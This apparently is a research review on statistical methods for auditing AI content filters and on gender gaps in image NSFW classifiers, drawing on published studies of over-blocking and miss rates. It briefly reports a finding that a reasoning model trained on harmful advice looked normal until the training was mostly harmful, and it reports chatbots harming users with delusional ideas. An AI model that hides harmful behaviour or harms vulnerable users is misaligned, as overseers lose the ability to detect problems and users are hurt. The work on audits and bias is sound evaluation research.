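*pairs needed = 7.85 × share of pairs with different results ÷ gap²*

In the worked example, 12.5% of pairs had different results. Detecting a gap of 5 points therefore takes 7.85 × 0.125 ÷ 0.05², or about 390 pairs. Detecting half that gap takes four times as many, about 1,570. A finding of "no significant difference" from an audit of 50 pairs is therefore weak evidence that there is no gap.

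Even a rate of zero has a margin of error. Suppose a service blocks none of 300 independent requests. If its true block rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no blocks would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so we can't confidently rule out a rate of 1%. As a rule of thumb, after *n* trials without a block, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. A rate of 100% also has a margin of error. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), two models refused all 100 harmful prompts in a language. The usual resampling method would have given an interval with no width, so the researchers used another formula, which put the true rate between 96% and 100%.

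These calculations assume independent trials. Sending one prompt 300 times shows a lot about that prompt and almost nothing about others.

### Random answers and shared templates

Suppose a system randomly refuses a borderline request 30% of the time, whoever the subject is. A tester who tries each version once has a 21% chance (0.3 × 0.7) of seeing it refuse the woman's version and accept the man's. Screenshots of that result would look like discrimination. McNemar's test accounts for this because the opposite result is equally likely when the refusal rates are the same, but the random disagreements still make a real gap harder to detect.

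Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often such changes happen. He sent 876 harmful prompts to four small open models under 20 settings, varying the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how randomly a model chooses words. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts got different labels in different runs. At temperature 0, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% still changed, partly because the judge made errors. In one model examined more closely, labels were by far the least stable for requests for copyrighted text and the most stable for requests about self-harm. Larsen suggests that responses vary where the boundary of harm is unclear. If so, responses to requests for mildly suggestive pictures may be unstable too.

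The remedy is to run every request several times and use the share of runs that end in a block. The unit of analysis is still the pair, so 400 pairs with ten runs each count as 400 data points. Each extra run helps less than the last. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, two runs per question cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third and four runs cut it by half. More runs could never cut it by more than two thirds, but adding questions can keep reducing it. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to get steadier results, because this changes the behavior under test.

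In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) recommends first comparing a model with itself. In a gender audit, this would mean sending the women's requests twice and comparing the two batches as if one came from women and the other from men. Any gap between these batches is noise. If it is often as large as the gap between the women's and men's requests, the audit is too small to tell that gap from chance.

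Templates cause a different problem. Suppose the 400 pairs come from 40 templates, each filled in ten ways. If the filter reacts to something in the wording of one template, all ten of its pairs may lean the same way, and the audit contains less information than 400 separate ideas would. With equal-sized groups, the correction is:

*corrected standard error = standard error × √(1 + (pairs per template − 1) × correlation within templates)*

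With a modest correlation of 0.2, the standard error in the worked example grows from 1.75 to 2.9 points. The interval becomes −0.7 to 10.7 and the p-value rises to about 0.09, so the auditor could no longer rule out chance. Miller found a larger correction on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where the correct standard error was three times the naive one. When the correlation is unknown, software can repeatedly draw whole templates at random and recalculate the gap each time. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free tool that does this.

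*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found that wording and the choice of model can also change refusal rates, so testing one phrasing on one model is not enough to draw conclusions about chatbots in general.

### Testing many categories at once

An auditor may want to know whether the gap is larger for swimwear than for sport, or for violence than for sex. If a filter ignores gender and the auditor tests 20 independent categories, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

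The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 20 tests, a result needs a p-value below 0.0025. The worked example, at 0.005, would pass if it were the only comparison the auditor had planned, but would fail if it were the most striking of 20 categories. Holm's method is less strict but gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 ÷ 20, the next with 0.05 ÷ 19 and so on, and stops at the first failure. The looser Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it flags, which suits a first search for categories worth a closer look.

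*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) compared language models' scores on knowledge questions when the models were given personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 720 McNemar tests, five were significant before a Bonferroni correction and two afterwards. Someone who saw only those five might have reported that personas change a model's scores.

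The correction must cover every comparison the auditor made, including those left unreported. An auditor can also explore freely and then retest the most promising categories on new material. Kaplan, for example, did a preliminary run on seven kinds of behavior, chose the two with the clearest changes, wrote new questions for them and reported only the new results.

### Moving the threshold

Everything so far describes the gap at one threshold. At another, it may even reverse. In these invented results, each gap is the rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points:

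| Threshold | Allowed items blocked (women / men) | Gap | Forbidden items missed (women / men) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 40% / 46% | −6 | 2% / 1% | +1 |
| 0.5 | 22% / 18% | +4 | 6% / 8% | −2 |
| 0.7 | 12% / 3% | +9 | 15% / 24% | −9 |
| 0.9 | 2% / 1% | +1 | 55% / 60% | −5 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 more than doubles the gap in over-blocking. A threshold of 0.9 almost removes the gap, and a threshold of 0.3 reverses it. This happens because many of the men's harmless pictures score between 0.3 and 0.5, while more of the women's score above 0.7. An auditor who can see a classifier's scores should report the gap across the whole range of thresholds and mark the one in use.

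Both error rates are needed to interpret such a gap. At 0.7, a test with only allowed items would show that the filter is unfair to women, whose harmless pictures it blocks four times as often as men's, but would miss that it is worse at catching forbidden pictures of men. Together, the two error rates suggest that the filter is more likely to flag pictures of women in general, rather than simply less accurate for them. At 0.9, over-blocking is rare and almost equal, but only because the filter lets through more than half of the forbidden pictures. Making one error rate equal for men and women can also leave the other unequal.

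There is little evidence on how filter thresholds affect gender differences. Khorramrouz and Levy asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for harmful text about various groups, with its adjustable filters either off or set to block only content very likely to be unsafe. The overall rates of compliance and refusal hardly changed, but the statistic for differences among five gender groups roughly doubled, from 293 to 622, so those differences may have grown. The five groups included transgender and non-binary people, and the statistic alone doesn't show whether the gap between men and women grew. The researchers ran each prompt only once per setting.

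### Dating and repeating the test

A company can change a hosted model without changing its name. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how ChatGPT-5 responded to users with delusional ideas. They ran the test twice through OpenAI's developer interface, two months apart and under the same model name, and the balance of harmful and helpful behavior reversed. Results also differed by interface, with GPT-4o showing nearly twice as much harmful behavior through the developer interface as in the ChatGPT app, which most people use.

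An audit should state its dates, the exact model name, the interface and the settings, including whether the model reasons before it answers, which can affect the results. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on varying amounts of harmful medical advice. With reasoning on, its answers looked normal until 90% of the training material was harmful, but with reasoning off, they grew steadily worse as the harmful share rose.

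The auditor should also send the two versions of each pair close together and in random order. If all the women's requests go out on Monday and all the men's on Thursday, an update on Wednesday could look like a gender gap.

To find out whether a gap has changed, the auditor can send the same pairs again later. A model judge may also have changed by then, so it is safer to save every response and have one version of the judge grade both rounds. The auditor must then test the change itself. Suppose the gap was 5 points in March and 3 points in May, each with a standard error of 1.75. If the two rounds are independent, the change of 2 points has a standard error of about 2.5. Chance could easily explain a change that small, so it is weak evidence that the company fixed the problem, even though the March gap is statistically significant and the May gap is not.

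## Do image classifiers rate women as more sexual than men?

Most of the image classifiers that researchers have tested flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. The gap ranges from almost nothing to about 18 percentage points, depending on the classifier and the photographs, and some newer models are stricter on men. Researchers know much less about whether classifiers miss more forbidden sexual content for one sex than the other, because hardly anyone has measured the misses separately for women and men.

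### The Guardian's photographs

For a small fee, any business can use image classifiers from Google, Microsoft and Amazon to find sexual or violent pictures. For *‘There Is No Standard’* (2023), a Guardian investigation supported by the Pulitzer Center, two journalists used these tools to analyze hundreds of photographs of men and women in underwear, exercising, or having medical tests that involved partial nudity. The journalists concluded that the tools tagged women in everyday situations as suggestive and rated women as racier than men in comparable pictures.

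The article gives the most figures for Microsoft's tool, whose score is its confidence that a label applies:

| Picture | Label | Microsoft's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration of a breast examination | Explicitly sexual | 82% |
| Pregnant belly | Sexually suggestive | 90% |
| Two women in underwear | Racy | 96% |
| Two men in underwear | Racy | 14% |
| Bare-chested man in long trousers | Racy | Under 22% |
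| The same man wearing a bra | Racy | 97% |
| The same man with a bra next to him | Racy | 99% |

Google's tool gave the breast examination its highest raciness rating and rated the pregnant belly "very likely" to be racy. Amazon's tool labeled the examination "explicit nudity", which may be a fair description of the picture. But "explicitly sexual" is wrong for a medical demonstration from the US National Cancer Institute.

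The man in the last three rows is Gianluca Mauro, one of the journalists. His test is the best controlled of the set because only the bra changes. The bra raised the score just as much when he wasn't wearing it, so Microsoft's tool was reacting to the garment and not to a woman's body. This complicates the article's conclusion, because if the two women in underwear were wearing bras, that alone could explain most of the difference between 96% and 14%. The consequences would still fall almost entirely on women, since they are the ones who wear bras.

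Mauro also looked for effects on LinkedIn, which Microsoft owns. A post with the picture of the two women in underwear got eight views in an hour, and one with the two men got 655. In 2021, a post showing two women in tube tops got 29 views in an hour, and the same text with a different picture got 849. LinkedIn may well have limited the reach of the women's pictures, but these are single posts, and view counts also depend on when a post goes up and who is online. In its reply, LinkedIn mentioned automated techniques, human reviewers and reports from members, but not raciness scores.

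Microsoft disputed the finding. Natasha Crampton, its chief responsible AI officer, had a team investigate and said the initial results did not suggest a higher rate of false positives for women, but the article gives no figures from that check. Google said it was still improving its classifiers. Amazon said its tool only returns labels for human moderators to evaluate and does not decide what is appropriate. The customer does set the rule and the threshold, but a customer who relies on biased scores will still treat men and women differently.

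The investigation can't show how large the gap is. The journalists chose the photographs themselves, and the article prints only a handful of the hundreds of scores, with no averages for men and women. It lists exercise among the things that make the difference worse but gives no scores for exercise pictures. The pictures of a breast examination and a pregnant belly are good evidence of over-blocking, which matters to a midwife or a cancer charity. But the article includes no comparable pictures of men, so we can't tell how the tools would score a man's medical picture.

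### Three classifiers and 22,734 photographs

A systematic count came a year later. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, tested three classifiers that AI developers had used to clean training data or to check generated pictures:

- NSFW-CNN is an image-recognition network that sorts pictures into five categories: neutral, drawings, "sexy", porn and hentai (pornographic anime). It flags a picture if the porn score is above 0.7, so a picture that is merely "sexy" should pass.
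- The CLIP-classifier takes the numerical summary that CLIP makes of a picture and feeds it to a small network, which learned from about 242,000 labeled web images. Its threshold is also 0.7. The organisation LAION supplied it alongside its huge LAION-5B dataset, for users who wanted to filter the data themselves.
- Stable Diffusion's safety checker (in version 1.5) also starts from CLIP's summary, but compares it with 17 NSFW concepts and flags the picture if it is close enough to any of them. The user then gets a black image. The developers have not disclosed the 17 concepts.

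The photographs came from two collections in which people had already labeled the subjects' perceived gender. One was GCC, a set of captioned web images, with the PHASE labels (4,037 pictures of women and 7,069 of men). The other was MSCOCO, a standard dataset for training image-recognition systems (3,611 of women and 8,017 of men). Leu and colleagues left out pictures that showed both men and women and treated the rest as harmless, so every flag counted as a false positive.

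| Classifier | Photographs | Women wrongly flagged | Men wrongly flagged | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-CNN | GCC | 1.25% | 0.21% | 1.04 |
| NSFW-CNN | MSCOCO | 0.83% | 0.24% | 0.59 |
| CLIP-classifier | GCC | 18.53% | 0.66% | 17.87 |
| CLIP-classifier | MSCOCO | 5.12% | 0.80% | 4.33 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | GCC | 5.55% | 4.11% | 1.43 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | MSCOCO | 1.25% | 1.24% | 0.01 |

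The CLIP-classifier stood out for flagging women's pictures 28 times as often as men's on GCC and more than six times as often on MSCOCO. NSFW-CNN made few errors of any kind, but it also flagged women's pictures several times as often as men's in both collections.

The Stable Diffusion checker is the most relevant to image generators, and its gap between women and men is small. On GCC, the 95% confidence interval for two unmatched groups is about 0.6 to 2.3 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. On MSCOCO, the interval is about −0.4 to 0.4 points, which rules out a gap of half a point on similar photographs.

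As a control, the researchers also ran 11,685 pictures without people through all three classifiers. The CLIP-classifier flagged one, so nearly all its false alarms come from pictures of people. NSFW-CNN flagged ten. (The paper gives this as 0.397%, but ten out of 11,685 is 0.09%.) The Stable Diffusion checker flagged 131, or 1.1%, which is almost the same as its rate for men and women on MSCOCO, so the presence of a person seems to have made hardly any difference to it on those photographs.

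Using the CLIP-classifier to clean the GCC pictures in the test would remove roughly 750 harmless pictures of women and fewer than 50 of men. The share of pictures showing women would fall from 36.3% to about 32%. Leu and colleagues point out that image datasets already contain far more men than women, and that models trained on unbalanced data can amplify the imbalance.

### How much of the gap is about gender?

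Clothing and pose may account for part of the 18-point gap, because nobody matched the photographs for either. GCC's creators collected its pictures from the web with fairly loose rules, and the researchers suspect it has more images resembling NSFW content than MSCOCO does. Some of the flagged pictures may therefore be borderline cases rather than clear errors. But when the researchers looked through them, most of the women were doing ordinary things such as playing sport, eating or posing for a camera.

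Age could explain part of the gap. The CLIP-classifier flagged 12.3% of the GCC pictures of people who looked 15 to 29, but only 3.5% of those who looked 30 to 64. If the women in GCC tend to look younger than the men, they would get more flags for that reason. But no age group had a rate above 12.3%, so a classifier that reacted only to age could not have flagged 18.5% of the women. (This is approximate, because the age results cover only 6,483 of the 11,106 pictures.)

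Leu and colleagues made heatmaps showing which parts of a picture contributed most to its score. For the two CLIP-based classifiers, they used RISE, which repeatedly hides random parts of a picture and records how the score changes. If hiding the face lowers the score, the heatmap highlights the face.

In almost every picture that the CLIP-classifier wrongly flagged, the heatmap highlighted the face. One picture shows a woman beside a man with much more bare skin, and the heatmap centers on her face. The researchers concluded that women's faces were a stronger signal than men's naked torsos. Women's faces also set off NSFW-CNN, as did hands and people eating. Faces had less effect on the Stable Diffusion checker, whose errors involved sausages, bananas and the holes in donuts. Relatively few pictures of men set off the classifiers, and a significant portion of those showed men with feminine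 or gender-nonconforming features.

This evidence is suggestive but not proof. The researchers described selected examples and did not count how often each pattern occurred. They also examined pictures that the classifiers had flagged, but heatmaps might highlight faces in unflagged pictures too. A heatmap also can't show why a face matters to the result. The classifier could be responding to makeup, youth, an open mouth or a close-up view. A more direct test would blur the faces and count how many flags disappear.

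Leu and colleagues also decided not to measure miss rates, because reliable collections of NSFW images are scarce and downloading such material raises ethical problems. Without miss rates, we can't tell whether the CLIP-classifier is stricter on pictures of women in general or less accurate for them.

### Newer models on the same photographs

A vision-language model might ignore gender because it can read a written policy along with the picture and apply the rule. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) tested this on the same PHASE-labeled GCC photographs by comparing the older kind of NSFW classifier with vision-language models that follow instructions, make a moderation decision and explain it in words.

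Two models were stricter on pictures of men, and two removed more pictures of women. The models also differed widely in how strict they were overall. The models that reasoned about the picture were not consistently less biased, but a human reviewer can check their written reasons.

Two models flagged more men than women, so the direction of the gap must depend partly on the model. The photographs were unmatched, but if the women in GCC were dressed or posed more suggestively and that explained the whole gap, every model should flag more women. However, moderation can cover more than sexual content. If the models also flagged weapons or dangerous behavior, for example, they might flag more pictures of men, and this could hide a stricter standard for women's bodies.

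A model's instructions may also affect its gender gap. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models different amounts of the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. With only the names and short definitions of the forbidden categories, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding the detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the flagging rate. Models also disagreed about categories, and one often labeled adult content "sexual" where another labeled it "porn". The study examined accuracy, not gender, but its results suggest that the gender gap could change with the wording of the policy in the prompt. An audit of such a model should therefore use the platform's own instructions.

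### Paintings of nudes

Testing classifiers on nudes keeps differences in clothing from affecting the comparison. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) ran three publicly available classifiers on 3,173 artworks tagged "female nude" or "male nude" in the online collection WikiArt. The classifiers were NudeNet, OpenNSFW2 (a version of Yahoo's model) and Private Detector (from the dating app Bumble). They also measured what share of 3,043 pornographic images from Reddit each classifier caught.

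| Classifier | Female nudes flagged | Male nudes flagged | Pornography caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged female nudes significantly more often than male nudes, by about three percentage points. OpenNSFW2 flagged more than a third of each. The pattern also varied with the age of the work. For art made since 2000, NudeNet flagged 7.9% of female nudes and 1.0% of male nudes, but for art from 1800 to 1850, OpenNSFW2 flagged 45.5% of female nudes and 55.7% of male nudes.

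All three classifiers agreed that 81 of the works were unsafe, and 75 of these (93%) showed at least one female body. WikiArt has about four times as many female nudes as male ones, so about 80% of nudes picked at random would be female. The share among the flagged works is only about 13 percentage points higher.

With clothing no longer a factor, the remaining gaps are much closer to those of NSFW-CNN and the Stable Diffusion checker than to the CLIP-classifier's 18 points. The comparison is still imperfect because artists may have painted women in more erotic poses than men, and the collection includes many styles and periods. Calling these flags false positives also depends on Riccio and colleagues' stated assumption that artistic nudity should count as safe. A platform that bans all nudity would count the same flags as correct and the unflagged nudes as misses.

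Classifiers like these may differ from the ones that platforms use. Riccio and colleagues also tested the three classifiers on 143 artworks that social media platforms, mostly Instagram, had censored. The classifiers flagged only 22% to 48% of them. The researchers suggest that classifiers may have improved since the works were censored, or that platforms use stricter models or have their own rules about nudity in art.

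### Harmful pictures that get through

Private Detector flagged the fewest artworks, but it missed almost 28% of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art.

They did not calculate miss rates for women and men separately. They did look at the pornography that their own CLIP-based classifier missed, about 17% of the total. None of it showed intercourse, and most of it showed women in refined poses and lighting. The classifier may miss pornography of women more often, or most of the pornography in the sample may have shown women. It is impossible to tell without knowing how many pictures of women and of men the sample contained.

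*What counts as harm?* (2026), a study in *Big Data & Society*, tested whether commercial image-recognition tools could detect men's violence against women in 100 thumbnails from pornography. The tools missed acts such as strangulation but flagged guns as violent. The study attributes these failures to sexist assumptions in the training data, moderation standards centered on men, and biased developers. It argues that the resulting systems treat violence and pornography as mutually exclusive.

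This failure matters most on platforms that allow pornography but ban sexual violence. A platform that bans all pornography will block a picture of strangulation as long as the tool classifies it as pornographic, even if the tool misses the violence. The study did not include a comparison with violence against men, so it does not show that the tools miss violence against women at a higher rate. But if the victims in pornography are mostly women, as the study's focus implies, women will suffer most from the failure even if the miss rates are equal. The study also uses feminist scholars' definition of harm, which is broader than what many written policies forbid, so some of the failures it counts may be cases where the tool applied a narrower rule.

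### Current commercial services

The Guardian ran some of its tests as early as 2021, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon may have changed their classifiers several times since. Public tests of the current versions that report results separately for men and women are hard to find. This lack of tests matters for researchers as well as platforms. For example, the NSFW detector used in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* might flag more women, which the study acknowledges by citing The Guardian's investigation.

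Majumdar and colleagues recently estimated the overall errors of Bluesky's moderation system. Bluesky uses software from the company Hive to label sexual content, nudity, graphic images and self-harm, while human moderators handle threats, rudeness and intolerance. The researchers had people check 1,000 random posts from 2025 against Bluesky's policy. Bluesky's system had caught only 12% of the harmful posts but had not flagged any harmless ones. Four vision-language models caught 58% to 67% of the harmful posts, but 45% to 69% of the posts they flagged were harmless. In a separate sample of posts that Bluesky had labeled harmful, the reviewers considered about 16% harmless.

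These figures cover every kind of harm, so they are not miss rates for sexual content. They also help explain why miss rates by gender are so rarely reported. Only 27 of the random posts (2.7%) were harmful, and only some of those would have been sexual pictures of one identifiable man or woman. Reviewers would have to check about 15,000 random posts to find even 400 harmful ones of any kind.

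## Why do image classifiers differ by gender, and what has reduced the difference?

The best-supported explanation is that women appear in a large share of the sexual pictures used to train classifiers, so the classifiers learn to treat a woman's face or body as a sign of sexual content. Models that link pictures with text make a similar association, and some companies' label lists deliberately treat male and female bodies differently. There is little direct evidence about the people who label the pictures. The clearest figures for women and men before and after a fix come from OpenAI and concern a filter for training data. Most tests of other remedies report only combined results for women and men.

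### Women in the training pictures

ImageNet, a collection of labeled web photographs, was for years the standard training material for image recognition. Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, examined its best-known subset, which has about 1.3 million pictures in 1,000 classes. Face-analysis software found 73,746 men and 26,840 women, so women made up about 27% of the people. But the classes that an NSFW classifier scored highest on average for sexual content showed mostly young women. They included "bikini" (0.86 out of 1), two classes of one-piece swimsuit (0.80 and 0.77), "miniskirt" (0.62) and "brassiere" (0.61).

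The classifier may have overrated women, so these scores are weak evidence on their own. Five volunteers therefore checked about 7,000 pictures from the high-scoring classes. They agreed that 61, under 1%, were pornographic, showed exposed private parts or were voyeuristic, such as beach photographs taken without consent. Most of the high scores therefore probably reflect revealing clothes.

Later datasets contain far more pornography. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) reports that searches of LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned web pictures, returned pornography for harmless words such as "aunty" and "nun". Of the 37,769 entries with "Latina" in the caption, 28% also had a word such as "porn" or "sex" in the caption or web address. For "desi", a word for South Asian people, the share was 34%. These counts are rough because the word list included "hot"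 and "adult", and there is no matching count for words about men. The dataset's own NSFW flag marked only 164 of the 11,782 "desi" entries with such a word as NSFW, and marked 9,327 as unlikely to be.

Models seem to learn gender associations from their training data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labeled the perceived gender of nearly 200 million people in the same dataset, of whom 42% were men and 35% women. For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor", they calculated how often the matching pictures showed women and measured how strongly the image-text model CLIP linked the word with women. The share of pictures showing women predicted about 60 to 70% of the variation in the strength of CLIP's link, and the result for Stable Diffusion was similar. The words were mostly social roles and occupations, so this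 supports the general mechanism but not the specific link between women and sex.

Men appeared with crime-related words 57% more often than expected. A violence filter trained on such data could therefore be too strict on men, for the same reason that a sexual-content filter could be too strict on women.

### How "woman" becomes a shortcut for "sexual"

Suppose a company trains a classifier on 5,000 pictures (the counts are invented):

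| Subject | Sexual | Harmless | Share that is sexual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 800 | 1,200 | 40% |
| Men | 200 | 2,800 | 6.7% |

The classifier then has to score two closely matched beach photographs, one of a woman and one of a man.

1. Going by gender alone, the odds that the picture is sexual are 800 to 1,200 for the woman, or 2 to 3. For the man they are 200 to 2,800, or 1 to 14.
2. Both pictures show a lot of bare skin. Suppose that this is six times as common in sexual pictures as in harmless ones, for women and men alike. The odds become six times as high, which makes them 4 to 1 for the woman and 3 to 7 for the man.
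3. Converted to scores, that is 0.8 for the woman and 0.3 for the man. With a threshold of 0.7, the system blocks her picture and shows his.

A neural network does not do this sum explicitly, but training pushes it towards similar scores because they are right on average for the training pictures. For the same reason, a test on more pictures from the same source would not reveal a problem. The scores become inaccurate when the company uses the classifier on holiday photographs, very few of which are sexual, whoever is in them.

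The shortcut also makes the classifier miss sexual pictures of men. If a sexual picture contains evidence that is 14 times as common in sexual pictures as in harmless ones, it scores 0.9 when the subject is a woman and 0.5 when the subject is a man, so the man's picture gets through. If the evidence is 1,000 times as common, both score above 0.98 and gender hardly matters. A classifier with this fault would treat women and men most differently in ambiguous pictures, such as those taken at beaches and gyms.

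### What CLIP contributes

Many image classifiers work from embeddings, which are numerical summaries of pictures, instead of the pictures themselves. LAION's CLIP-classifier, Stable Diffusion's safety checker and DALL·E 3's output classifier all use embeddings from CLIP. If CLIP places pictures of women closer to sexual words than pictures of men, a classifier built on its embeddings can easily learn the same association.

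Wolfe, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification*, tested nine CLIP models for this. They collected 20 pictures of women and 20 of men for each of three fields (science, medicine and business) and left out anything suggestive. For each picture, they took its average similarity to phrases such as "person to kiss" and subtracted its average similarity to job titles such as "chief executive officer". Then they compared women with men:

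*effect size = (women's average − men's average) ÷ standard deviation of all the pictures*

The link between women and sex was statistically significant in eight of the nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The effect size reached 1.20 for business; by convention, 0.8 is large.

The measure subtracts one similarity from another, so it would also be positive if CLIP linked women less closely than men with being an executive, but no more closely with sex. Either pattern is a bias, but only a closer link between women and sex would directly cause errors in an NSFW classifier.

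A biased embedding doesn't always produce an equally biased classifier. The CLIP-classifier and the Stable Diffusion checker both build on CLIP, but the CLIP-classifier had a far larger gender gap on the same web photographs. The examples and rules that developers add on top must therefore matter a great deal. Skewed early training doesn't always produce a gender gap either. OpenNSFW2 flagged female and male nudes in art about equally often, although its developers started from a network trained on ImageNet.

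### Annotators and label lists

People decide which training pictures count as sexual, and they may judge the same pose or garment more strictly on a woman. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026), a study of the models that score generated images, warns that NSFW classifiers encode subjective judgments that may lead them to flag certain identities or bodies more. But there is little direct evidence. Wolfe and colleagues had two researchers label 200 generated pictures of 18-year-old men and women as sexualized or not, and compared their labels with an NSFW detector's. The detector called fewer pictures sexualized than either researcher did. It was therefore not stricter than people on those pictures, though people and detector could share a bias. Researchers could test for that by showing annotators matched pictures of men and women and comparing the ratings.

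The labels used to train a classifier often come from another classifier. According to Riccio and colleagues, NudeNet's early training used 160,000 pictures that Yahoo's NSFW model had labeled. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) reports that the picture-sharing site CivitAI rates its images with Amazon's Rekognition tool, open-source NSFW classifiers and manual reviews. A new classifier trained on such ratings may copy the old one's errors.

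A difference can also be deliberate. In February 2024, Amazon's cloud division expanded Rekognition's label list from two levels to three and added 26 labels (AWS, 2024). AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* lists an exposed female nipple under "Explicit" and an exposed male nipple under a milder category for non-explicit nudity. A customer who blocks everything "Explicit" will block topless women and allow topless men, even if the classifier never makes a mistake. The old list already had this distinction, with "Barechested Male" under "Suggestive".

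Women's and men's swimwear also have separate labels, but at the same level. Both used to count as "Suggestive" and now have their own category, so a customer can allow swimwear without allowing partial nudity. Hive's *Visual Moderation* documentation likewise lists separate classes for female and male nudity, alongside a general NSFW class that covers both. Separate labels make unequal rules for women and men easy to apply and easy to notice.

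### The DALL·E 2 filter that removed women

OpenAI ran into the problem while preparing DALL·E 2, the image generator it released in 2022. To keep the model from learning to draw graphic violence and sexual content, it trained classifiers to find such pictures among its hundreds of millions of training images and removed those pictures.

OpenAI started with a few hundred examples for each category. People then labeled pictures that the classifiers were likely to get wrong, including pictures similar to ones the classifiers had missed. The company then ran the classifiers over the whole dataset with a strict threshold, because it is easier to train a model on something later than to remove what it has already learned. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of what they removed did not break OpenAI's policy.

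To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The filtered version produced less explicit content, as intended. But for the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version produced more images of men than women, and the filtered version produced almost only images of men.

OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company suggested that the dataset may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased. Caption counts cannot distinguish between these causes, so someone would have to check the removed pictures of women and men against the definition of sexual content.

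The overall shift was also fairly small. If the two words had started out equally common, "woman" would have gone from 50% to about 48% of the total. That seems too small a change to explain why the model showed nearly every chief executive as a man. The filters may have removed more of the pictures of women in business, or the model may have amplified a modest imbalance.

### How reweighting works

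OpenAI gave more weight to remaining pictures of the kinds that the filters had thinned out, rather than putting the removed pictures back. In its example, a dataset is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, which leaves two cats for every dog. Counting the model's error on each dog picture double during training has the same effect as showing every dog twice, which restores the equal balance.

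For real data, nobody has to list the affected groups by hand:

1. Take equal numbers of pictures from the unfiltered and the filtered dataset.
2. Train a small classifier to guess which dataset a picture came from.
3. Give each remaining picture this weight:

*weight = probability that it came from the unfiltered data ÷ probability that it came from the filtered data*

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, because pictures like it are four times as common before filtering as after.

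The classifier has to be fairly crude. OpenAI used a simple model on top of a small version of CLIP so that it would learn broad categories and not reproduce the filter exactly. A perfect copy of the filter would be useless here because every remaining picture has already passed the filter, so the copy would give them all the same weight.

After reweighting, the frequency of one word changed by 1% and the other by −1%, so the difference between them shrank from 8 points to 2. OpenAI's post lists "man" and "woman" in a different order here, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which word. When OpenAI trained the filtered model further with the new weights, its pictures also came much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts that had shown bias.

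This restored the balance of the original data, which still favored male chief executives, but not its variety, because a few remaining pictures had to represent many lost ones. The method's big advantage is that it brings back no explicit pictures, so it should add little harmful content, although OpenAI gave no figures for this.

### Narrower filters for DALL·E 3

For DALL·E 3, OpenAI changed the filters themselves. It wrote in the system card that it had "lowered the threshold" on its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added more specific filters for important subcategories, such as graphic sexualization and hateful imagery. The broad filters must have become more lenient, because OpenAI also wrote that the change made the filters less selective, enlarged the training dataset and reduced the model's bias against drawing women. On the scale used so far, where a filter removes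 every image that scores above the threshold, a more lenient filter has a higher threshold, not a lower one.

OpenAI did not say how many pictures of women this saved. We can't work out the number from the finished model's pictures either. By default it drew people who tended to be white, female and young, but many other things affect whom a model draws.

The change did risk under-protection. Early versions of DALL·E 3 could still produce nudity and sexual content, and OpenAI relied on its other safeguards to stop it. This moved some of the filtering of sexual images from the training data to the finished images, where a biased classifier would block a user's picture instead of removing a training example.

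### A quality filter can remove women too

Filters that aren't designed for safety can also change the gender balance of training data. One standard filter in DataComp, a benchmark for methods of selecting training data, uses CLIP to keep the 30% of web pictures that best match their captions. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024) ran this filter on 12.8 million pictures and used Rekognition to label gender in a sample of about 11,000 with a single face. Men outnumbered women by 42% before filtering and by 64% afterwards.

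A second way of assigning gender gave a similar result, with 25% of the women's pictures and 28% of the men's passing. The size of that gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.4 to 5 points. Women passed less often than men among people who looked older than 20, but more often among those who looked younger.

Many of the pictures that remained after an NSFW filter still came from pornographic websites. Data filtering can therefore leave explicit material in while reducing the share of women. A developer who fixes only the safety filter may lose pictures of women again at the next step.

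### What the remedies cost in missed content

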